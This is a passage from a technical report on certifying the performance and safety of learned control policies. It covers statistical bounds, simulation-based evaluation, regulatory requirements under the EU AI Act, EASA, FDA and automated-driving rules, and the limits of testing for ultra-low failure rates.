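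The derivation assumes that only the first observation is wrong. Li and colleagues argue that an early error affects everything that follows, but their argument doesn't prove that the floor holds when the sensor stays wrong. Kumar's result suggests that the assumption may do little harm when the budget is the square root of a sum of squares. A user who wants protection against persistent errors needs a proof that covers them.

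#### Proof by intervals

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) certifies the original policy without adding noise to its observations. Abstract interpretation replaces numbers with sets guaranteed to contain them (here, intervals) and tracks those sets through the whole episode.

In their example, the state starts at 1, the policy chooses an action equal to the state it observes, and both the reward and the average next state equal the state plus the action. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5, so the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], and the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. With the same sensor error, the second action lies in [1, 3] and the second reward in [2.5, 5.5]. The total reward over the two steps lies between 4 and 8, so the floor is 4. With a perfect sensor, the total would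 be 6.

Intervals can also be far too wide, because they don't record how quantities are related. Suppose the policy subtracts the observed state to bring the system back to zero, so the true next state is always between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval calculation treats the state and the action as unrelated, so a starting interval of width 1 grows to width 3 after one step and 2,047 after ten. CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues, therefore includes the floor in the training objective, which favours policies whose intervals stay narrow.

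The calculation needs the environment's equations, so CAROL learns a model of the environment and widens every interval by a limit on the model's error. The guarantee holds only if the error stays within that limit. Yang and colleagues say that developers can measure the limit while building the model, but an error measured on recorded transitions may not hold for states that are in the intervals but not in the records. On four simulated robots, they report much higher certified floors for CAROL than for two other robust training methods.

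Both approaches concern errors in observation. Neither covers a worn wheel or a wet floor, which change what happens after the policy acts.

### A few real trials and many simulated ones

A developer can also measure the simulator's error in the policy's score and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim. The method draws a large set of situations at random, simulates all of them, and runs the real robot in a small random subset. It estimates the policy's real-world score by taking the average simulated score across all the situations and adding the average of real score minus simulated score in the subset. It also gives a confidence interval around the estimate that holds for finite samples.

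The experiments tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, with scores between 0 and 1. One policy had learned to move a tomato, and the other, π0, was a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 real trials, paired with simulations, and up to 700 or 2,100 further simulations. The analyses were repeated on 100 random draws of the data at 90 per cent confidence.

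| Policy and test | Correlation, real and simulated | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the average interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from real trials alone. More simulation would not have narrowed the interval much, because the 60 differences set a minimum width.

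The last row matters most for certification. That version of π0 scored 0.98 on average, so its real scores had little variation for the simulator to predict. As a rough rule, simulation helps with pass/fail outcomes only if the simulated result differs from the real one less often than the robot fails. A hospital with a failure limit of 1 per cent would need a simulator that correctly predicts the outcome of more than 99 runs in 100.

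SureSim's guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same population as the real ones. In the experiment, the extra situations came from a separate library of digital objects, filtered for similarity. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the estimate is about 0.05 too low, and the stated confidence doesn't account for this possible bias.

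*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies a two-stage version to delicate manipulation tasks. It computes one interval for the differences, which receives about 90 per cent of the error probability, and another for the simulated average.

#### Using the simulator only to place bets

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, do not need matching populations. They compute their interval entirely from real trials, using the same kind of betting game as the confidence sequences, and use the simulators only to guide how much to bet.

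Suppose the developer wants to rule out a success rate of 80 per cent or less. If the simulators predict 95 per cent, the gambler can bet so that each success multiplies her money by 0.95/0.80 and each failure by 0.05/0.20. The game is fair at a true success rate of 80 per cent, whatever the simulators predict. She reaches 20 units, enough for 95 per cent confidence, after 18 successes in a row. A gambler without a simulator who spreads her money evenly over all possible success rates needs 29, and one whose simulators wrongly predict 85 per cent needs 50. A bad simulator therefore increases the number of trials needed but can't make the certificate false. Chen and Weng give only synthetic examples, so how many trials their method saves on real robots is still unknown.

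Tangri and Calliess apply the same principle when nobody may run the new policy before approval. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and certifies them by reweighting real records of the policy already in use. The certificate is an upper bound on expected safety cost, and the method caps the importance weights. Capping is conservative for a lower bound on rewards, but it can make an upper bound on costs too low. The proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap, and users can check this by testing whether the capped weights still average 1.

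In three benchmark tasks, each with 20 training runs, Dejavu stayed within its 10 per cent limit on the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy, even though its training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. It also earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, the "real" environments were themselves simulated, and the experiments allowed up to ten million steps, more than most physical robots could perform.

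### From tested conditions to an operational design domain

An operational design domain has to be a region, such as "ramps of up to 6 degrees", but each test covers only one point in it. The hospital could test the robot at 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees and find an acceptable bound at each. Without a further assumption, these results prove nothing about 3 degrees, where a learned policy might switch to a different braking pattern and fail every time. A finer grid still leaves gaps, and it soon becomes impractical, since six conditions at five levels each make 15,625 combinations.

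A smoothness assumption makes it possible to bound the failure rate between measured points. Suppose the upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.7 per cent at both 2 and 4 degrees, and engineers can justify a claim that the rate changes by at most 0.3 percentage points per degree. Between those points, the bound is highest at 3 degrees, where it is 1.0 per cent, so the hospital's limit holds throughout the interval.

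A limit on the slope has to come from the physics or from the way the policy works. Test results on the grid can show that a proposed limit is too low, but they can't show that it is high enough, because the slope may spike between the points. For a smoothed policy, the overlap formula provides a limit for sensor errors. For changes in friction or load, a developer could use the simulation bound, though it will usually be too loose. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits statistical models to 100 real trials across camera angles, table heights and object positions. Such models are useful for choosing the next test, but their predictions between tested points depend on their own smoothness assumptions.

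The hospital can avoid the assumption by making a weaker claim. If it draws a new slope at random for each run, from the mix of slopes the robot will meet, the usual test bounds the average failure rate over that mix. But as with deliveries through the crowded lobby, that average can be low even if the robot always fails on a narrow range of slopes. A sensible plan is to use random draws to bound the overall rate and to test separately the conditions that engineers have reason to fear.

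The final boundary also has to allow for what the robot can measure in service. If its tilt sensor can be wrong by 1 degree and the evidence supports slopes of up to 6 degrees, the robot should turn back when the sensor reads 5. Staff rules or tests have to cover conditions the robot can't measure, such as a freshly waxed floor, and monitoring after release has to catch changes that nobody listed in advance.

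## What approval bodies ask for

The hospital and the telecom operator can accept a policy on whatever evidence satisfies them. A company that wants to sell the policy in a regulated market must also meet the approval body's requirements. It needs to know what it must show, whether it must meet a numerical threshold, whether a statistical bound counts as evidence, and whether the rules cover policies that learned from rewards or are still learning.

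### Mathematical certificates and legal certification

A performance certificate is a statement about one quantity, such as the probability that a delivery fails, whereas legal certification is a decision that a product meets a set of legal requirements. An authority or an accredited private body usually makes that decision, though some laws let manufacturers make it themselves. The requirements also cover matters that no performance bound addresses, such as instructions, record keeping, cybersecurity and human oversight.

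A product can have a performance certificate or approval without having both. Suppose the delivery robot fails four of its 1,000 test runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.91 per cent on its failure rate. An assessor could accept that calculation and still reject the robot because its emergency stop is unreliable. Another manufacturer might get its robot approved without computing any confidence bound, if the rules don't require one.

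Legal certification also doesn't include an error probability. European law gives some products a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat them as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption sets the burden of proof and doesn't give a probability that the product is compliant.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its technical duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. The telecom operator's control policies could count as high-risk if they serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. The clinic's treatment policy could also count if a company sold it as a medical device that needs independent assessment.

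Nobody has to meet these duties yet. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the supporting technical standards are late again. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the core requirements are unchanged.

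#### "Probabilistic thresholds"

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a performance certificate. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, as at 27 July 2026, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The words "prior defined" match the form that the hospital filled in before its test. But the article sets no threshold or confidence level, and the Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". One provider could read the term as a limit on the true failure probability, and show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot stays below it. Another could read it as a limit on the observed failure rate. If the limit is 1 per cent and the robot fails nine of 1,000 runs, it would pass on the observed rate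 of 0.9 per cent but fail on the true probability, because the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 1.6 per cent.

The article therefore allows a statistical bound but does not require one. A provider that wants a meaningful test should include the confidence level in the threshold.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It again sets no numerical threshold. The term "accuracy" suits a classifier, whose answer to one image is right or wrong, better than it suits a policy. Whether a treatment decision was good may only become clear several visits later, after other decisions have affected the patient. A provider could declare the policy's value or its failure probability per episode, since the Act does not specify which metric to use.

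#### Standards that are mostly unfinished

Technical standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are supposed to fill in these details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits the standard's reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then get the presumption of conformity.

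The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had appeared by October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns the provider's quality management system. A provider that follows it still has no officially recognised way to show that a policy is accurate enough.

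The standard on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date, just under 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. DIN gives the same date for the standard on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of the accuracy standard as requirements and guidance for accuracy in general, not for any particular sector, so the standard is unlikely to set a required failure rate for hospital robots.

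The draft risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is further along. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

This would change the hospital's test, which counts late deliveries and collisions as the same kind of failure. Suppose all four failures in 1,000 runs were late deliveries. If the hospital splits the 5 per cent error probability equally between the two kinds of failure, its upper bound is 0.37 per cent for collisions and 1.02 per cent for late deliveries. The bound for late deliveries is just over the old limit, but few people would insist on the same limit for both. The hospital would need to set and justify a separate threshold for each.

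DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The major standards listed in *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, include performance measurement for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, and evaluation methods for language and computer vision. No title on that list concerns policies that make a sequence of decisions. An international standard also doesn't give a presumption of conformity by itself.

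The first European versions may also change soon after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft to skip its final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation can then be addressed only in the next version.

#### Who checks, and what happens after an update

For most of the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider does its own conformity assessment. Authorities can inspect the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to review the test before sale. The telecom operator would still have good reason to run its own acceptance test. For medical devices, an independent assessor called a notified body normally checks whether the device meets the AI requirements when it assesses the rest of the device.

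The Act covers learned policies. Its definition of an AI system, which the draft risk-management standard repeats, includes systems that infer decisions from their inputs and may adapt after deployment. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

A change that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", so it doesn't trigger a new assessment. This helps a developer who can describe the retraining method, the test and the error budget in advance more than one who can only say that the policy will improve.

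According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A policy sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties if it is frozen but become subject to them if it is retrained. It is hard to say how much retraining counts as a significant change in design, because retraining may change the policy's behaviour completely without changing its code.

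### Aviation

The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, with the aim of maintaining the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this first proposal sets out a generic framework, and that EASA planned a second in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

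EASA's framework covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. Until then, the framework could cover a policy that learned to imitate recorded pilots through supervised learning, but not one with the same network and behaviour that learned from rewards. An aircraft that flew itself without human oversight would fall outside both levels, however it had learned.

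EASA has been interested in statistical guarantees for some time. An EASA report on a project with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, describes an earlier joint study, from 2020, of whether such networks could be trusted in safety-critical uses. Performance guarantees were among the challenges the study considered. A later EASA concept paper, with guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications, includes the objective that the applicant should provide quantifiable guarantees of how well the trained model generalises to data it hasn't seen. This objective is closer to a performance certificate than anything in the AI Act.

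A bound from statistical learning theory could help to meet this objective, but most such bounds assume independent inputs. This assumption is reasonable for a network that recognises runways in a sample of photographs. But the steps of a flight depend on one another, so a policy's developer would normally count each whole flight or approach as one observation, and would have far fewer observations than a sample of photographs provides.

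The guarantee would also be one of many items an approval body asks for. EASA's learning assurance process follows a W-shaped sequence, which adds data management, model training and model verification to the usual design and testing steps. EASA acknowledges that several areas still need research into efficient and practicable ways to show compliance.

Aviation has numerical safety targets, but they apply to aircraft functions, not to the learned model alone. In large aeroplanes, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which EASA's guidance interprets as a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers have no accepted way to assign such a small failure probability to software, so conventional software usually meets its share of this requirement through a strict development process. A learned policy would therefore need either a comparable process or a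 design in which its failure cannot cause a catastrophe.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices can go on sale. Depending on the regulatory route, the manufacturer must either provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective or show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither legal test has a general failure limit, so the manufacturer proposes and defends performance criteria for its own device.

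Confidence intervals are a normal part of this evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its main trial enrolled 900 patients and found a sensitivity of 87 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 82 to 91. The trial also had a reference diagnosis for each patient and took place in the kind of clinic where doctors would use the program. Without both, the interval would have been weak evidence of how accurately the program detects the disease in practice.

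The clinic's treatment policy would be a harder case because it changes what happens to patients. If doctors chose the treatments in the old charts, a floor computed from those charts would rest on an untestable assumption about confounding. The floor could still support an application for a trial. A controlled trial comparing the new policy with current care would give much stronger evidence, and its analysis could use the same lower bounds.

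#### Plans for future changes

A manufacturer may need a new submission for a significant change to a device, but not for changes the FDA authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such plans may particularly suit devices designed to evolve over time, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

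A predetermined change control plan has three main parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: a description of the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the modifications as based on the software's continued learning, so policies that keep learning are not excluded in principle.

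A plan for the clinic's policy might have the developer retrain it once a year for ten years on new records, without changing the diseases or patients it is for. The plan would require each new version to pass the kind of test described for the delivery robot's updates, with a total error probability of 5 per cent shared equally among the ten tests.

A statistical certificate seems more useful here than anywhere else in the approval process, because the FDA authorises the procedure once and doesn't review each new version before release. A known error probability gives the agency something definite to evaluate. But the guidance doesn't prescribe an error budget, and a manufacturer would still have to show that the test patients resemble the ones the device will treat.

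A policy that changed itself after every patient would be much harder to fit into a plan, because each version would be replaced before anyone could test it. The plan would have to rely on a guarantee for the learning algorithm, such as the certificates of Dann and colleagues. These certificates hold only for small or linear problems in which the environment doesn't change.

### Automated driving

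Rules for automated vehicles are among the most concrete about performance. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The regulation uses models of a competent and careful driver to show which collisions count as preventable in particular traffic situations. Approval authorities audit the manufacturer's safety work and test the system on tracks and public roads.

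The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, comes closest to setting a numerical limit, with an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. Manufacturers can use other measures if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. An upper confidence bound on the fatality rate could be compared directly with the 10⁻⁷ criterion, provided the driving hours came from the vehicle's operational design domain.

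In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A certificate that a vehicle meets this standard would have to bound the difference between its crash rate and that of such drivers. The drivers' rate is difficult to measure because national crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or on the phone, and nobody keeps separate records for careful drivers. The crash rate of ordinary drivers is therefore too easy a baseline.

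UN working groups have drafted a general regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A performance certificate can be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer also has to explain why the test conditions represent real traffic and how it will respond to incidents. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, so there is no general federal approval process to which they could submit a performance certificate.

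None of these rules depends on how the driving policy learned, but retraining it after approval counts as a software update. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for deciding whether an update affects an approved system, so a car that keeps learning on the road does not automatically keep its approval.

### Frontier AI developers

The rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models concern catastrophic risks more than average performance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and their use of outside assessors. The developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't require a statistical performance bound.

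The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

A certificate could bound how often a model takes a forbidden action on tasks drawn from a specified collection. It would be much harder to specify a collection that represents everything users and attackers will try.

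### Which certificate fits which requirement

No regulator is publicly known to have approved a learned policy on a statistical performance bound alone. Such an approval would be surprising, since every regime above also requires information about design, use or monitoring. A bound can still satisfy a specific part of each requirement.

| Requirement | Certificate that could help | Evidence still missing |
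|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: tests against thresholds fixed beforehand | Upper bound on failure probability from fresh runs of a frozen policy, separately for each kind of harm | A justified threshold and confidence level; proof that the runs represent the intended use |
| AI Act, Article 15: declared accuracy | Lower bound on value or success rate | A finished accuracy standard; an agreed measure for sequences of decisions |
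| AI Act, Article 15: robustness | Bounds under stated sensor errors and changed conditions | A finished robustness standard; limits on the errors that occur in service |
| EASA: guarantees of generalisation | Held-out or PAC-Bayes bound over whole flights | Rules for reinforcement learning; enough independent flights |
| FDA: first authorisation | Lower bound on benefit from a controlled trial, with off-policy bounds as support | Clinical results for the policy itself; for old charts, a defensible limit on confounding |
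| FDA: planned changes | A fixed test for every version, with a shared error budget | Current, representative patients for each test; the agency's agreement to the procedure |
| Automated driving: no unreasonable risk | Upper bound on the rate of serious crashes within the operational design domain | Enough driving; a measured rate for careful human drivers where the rule compares the two |
| Frontier AI: published risk thresholds | Upper bound on forbidden actions over a stated set of tasks | A set of tasks that represents real use and attack |

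## Whether the evidence can reach the required failure rates

A few hundred runs without a failure are enough for a hospital to show that its delivery robot fails on less than 1 per cent of runs. Cars and aircraft have to fail far less often. The table applies the zero-failure formula to stricter limits, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Failure limit | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One in a million runs | about 3 million runs |
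| One death in 10 million hours (the EU's indicative criterion for fully automated vehicles) | about 30 million hours |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US roads, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| One in a billion hours (catastrophic failures in large aeroplanes) | about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that only just met the aircraft limit would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is why the limit is so strict.

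The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND research institute. The report estimates that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, for an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were safer at all.

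A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in 46 days. But a company with that many cars on the road has usually released them already, and the count restarts if the driving policy is updated during that time.

### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 argue that no statistical technique can remove this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a flight-control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear.

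Littlewood and Strigini also examine fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Retraining a policy after every failure has the same diminishing returns and can also introduce new faults.

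Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they derive the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. Anyone who claims better odds must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test.

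The same formula gives a higher chance of avoiding failure over short periods. After a million miles without a failure, the chance of driving another 100,000 without one is 91 per cent. This supports releasing a system in stages, increasing its exposure only as its record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a formal version of this approach called "confidence bootstrapping".

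### Adding what the assessor already believes

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior evidence without specifying a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most an engineering goal g. The method uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable answer.

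Suppose the assessor has confidence a in the goal and wants to show that the rate is at most b. The worst prior puts probability a exactly at g, where a clean record is least likely for a system that meets the goal. It puts the rest just above b, where a clean record is most likely for a system that is too dangerous. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

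a(1 − g)ⁿ / [ a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

The table applies this to the US road-death rate and gives the number of miles without a death that the assessor would need for 95 per cent confidence.

| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Goal: a hundredth of the human rate | Goal: half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |
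| 95% | none | none |

Prior confidence of 90 per cent that the cars meet the stricter goal cuts the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million, but prior confidence of 50 per cent barely reduces it. If the goal is the same as the limit, more driving never raises the worst-case confidence.

One source for the 90 per cent is the developer's record with earlier products. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n products all succeed, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the probability that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight earlier products, each similar to the new one and known to have met the goal, and few developers of learned policies have even one.

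A single death would also raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 700 million if the assessor rules out rates below a thousandth of the human rate, whereas the ordinary bound would need 435 million with one death. If the assessor rules out nothing, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there, because a policy that meets the goal might be one that almost never fails, and such a policy would be very unlikely to have caused the death.

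Salako and Muhammad show that leaving detail out of a log can also make the same system look safer. They study a monitor that can overrule a car's driving plan and can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one of their cases, an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further successes, but an assessor with the same prior beliefs who also knows the type of failure cannot regain it, however many successes follow.

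*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, statistical model and set of beliefs. The usual model assumes independent trials, and small departures from independence can change the result significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that favourable test results can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if that confidence was too weak to begin with. One explanation is that a long run without failures may be a single lucky streak when outcomes tend to repeat.

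### Simulating rare failures

Importance splitting estimates a small failure probability in stages. Suppose a simulated robot has to pass through five increasingly dangerous situations before it hits someone, and one run in ten continues at each of the six steps from the start to the collision. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever a run reaches a new situation, then starts many new runs from the saved states. Multiplying the six observed fractions gives an estimate of about one in a million.

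In the ideal case, where every saved state at a stage is equally dangerous, 1,000 runs at each stage give a standard error of about 23 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, rather than 6,000 in total.

Splitting works well only if failures develop through the chosen stages. If a neural network suddenly misclassifies a person as a shadow, the car may go straight from normal driving to a collision, and splitting could easily miss that failure.

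The estimate also applies only to the simulator. If the real robot has a camera fault that causes a collision once in 100,000 runs and the simulator omits it, the true rate is 11 times the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is correct.

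### Counting crashes or near misses

A tester can count events more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), from a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, suggests counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes in driverless cars from being fatal. Bishop read the required distance off the report's graph as about a million miles. Kalra and Paddock give 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries, again assuming that none occur.

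Crash counts can stand in for deaths only if crashes are no more deadly than before. US drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a driverless car crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill, it would easily pass a test based on crash counts and cause 50 per cent more deaths. This could happen if the car avoided minor bumps in car parks but sometimes failed to brake for pedestrians. Checking the ratio for driverless cars would require data on deaths, which the crash count was meant to replace.

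Near misses are even more common, but their link to deaths is weaker, and training a policy to avoid whatever counts as a near miss may weaken that link further. They are more useful for finding faults than for proving a death rate.

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who calls the RAND paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such mileage calculations. Ladkin himself complains that the RAND paper cites neither of the 1993 papers.

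### Proving a small part correct

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network drives safely in every situation, but an engineer may be able to prove something about a small component that limits what the network can do.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by at least 1 metre per second every second. It then travels 0.2 metres before reacting and at most 0.5 metres while braking. A controller that overrides the policy and brakes whenever an obstacle is within 0.7 metres therefore prevents contact with stationary obstacles. The proof holds for every possible policy, so it remains valid after retraining.

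The guarantee assumes that the sensor sees the obstacle and that the brakes perform as stated. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop and the guarantee fails, although the mathematics is still correct. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. They added in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it, which here means keeping the controller simple and separate from the network.

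### Adding an independent fallback

If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and an independent backup also fails once in 1,000, both fail together once in a million runs. About 3,000 failure-free runs of each therefore seem to replace 3 million failure-free runs of the pair.

Independence is a strong assumption because some situations are hard for any system. Suppose 1 per cent of runs are foggy, and each of two systems fails in 10 per cent of foggy runs and never otherwise. Each system then fails in one run in 1,000. If their failures are independent within foggy runs, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all runs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often than if all their failures were independent.

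Butler and Finelli describe an experiment on ordinary software in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Testing directly whether the backup fails independently of the policy again takes a very large number of runs. To show that the backup fails in at most one in 1,000 of the cases where the policy has failed, a tester needs about 3,000 policy failures in which the backup always works. If the policy fails once per 1,000 runs, collecting them takes about 3 million runs. The tester could provoke failures deliberately, but would then have to show that these resemble the natural ones. A backup with different sensors and a simpler task is still worth having, even if nobody can justify multiplying the two failure rates.

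### Doubt about the assumptions

Each of these methods reduces the amount of testing by adding an assumption, and the stated error probability holds only if the assumption is true. Let q be the probability that an assumption fails. In the worst case, its failure always makes the bound false, so the overall probability of a false claim is at most

(1 − q)δ + q.

With δ = 0.001 and q = 0.05, this is 5.1 per cent. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers it only to 5.0 per cent, and for a failure limit of 1 per cent it doubles the number of clean runs from 688 to 1,375. Halving the doubt about the assumption instead would lower the total to 2.6 per cent. (The δ comes from repeated sampling and q is usually a judgement, so the sum is a guide to where the uncertainty lies and not a measured frequency.)

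Doubt about the assumptions also limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious calculation in which the system always fails if an assumption is violated. If the chance of a violation is 5 per cent, the average failure probability is at least 5 per cent, however good the test results. If engineers can show that the system would fail at most 1 per cent of the time even without the assumption, the doubt contributes at most 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. That is useful for a delivery robot, but a target of one in a billion would require the assumptions to be almost certain.

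### Building the safety case

A safety case states a claim, gives the evidence, lists the assumptions that connect them, records the evidence against the claim, and names who checked it. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires developers to address "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might be wrong.

Suppose the hospital wants to justify using its robot for 40 deliveries a day on the ground floor. Before testing, it sets limits of 2 per cent for late deliveries, 0.5 per cent for any collision, and one in 100,000 deliveries for a collision fast enough to injure someone. It divides a total error probability of 5 per cent among the three limits, giving them 2, 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

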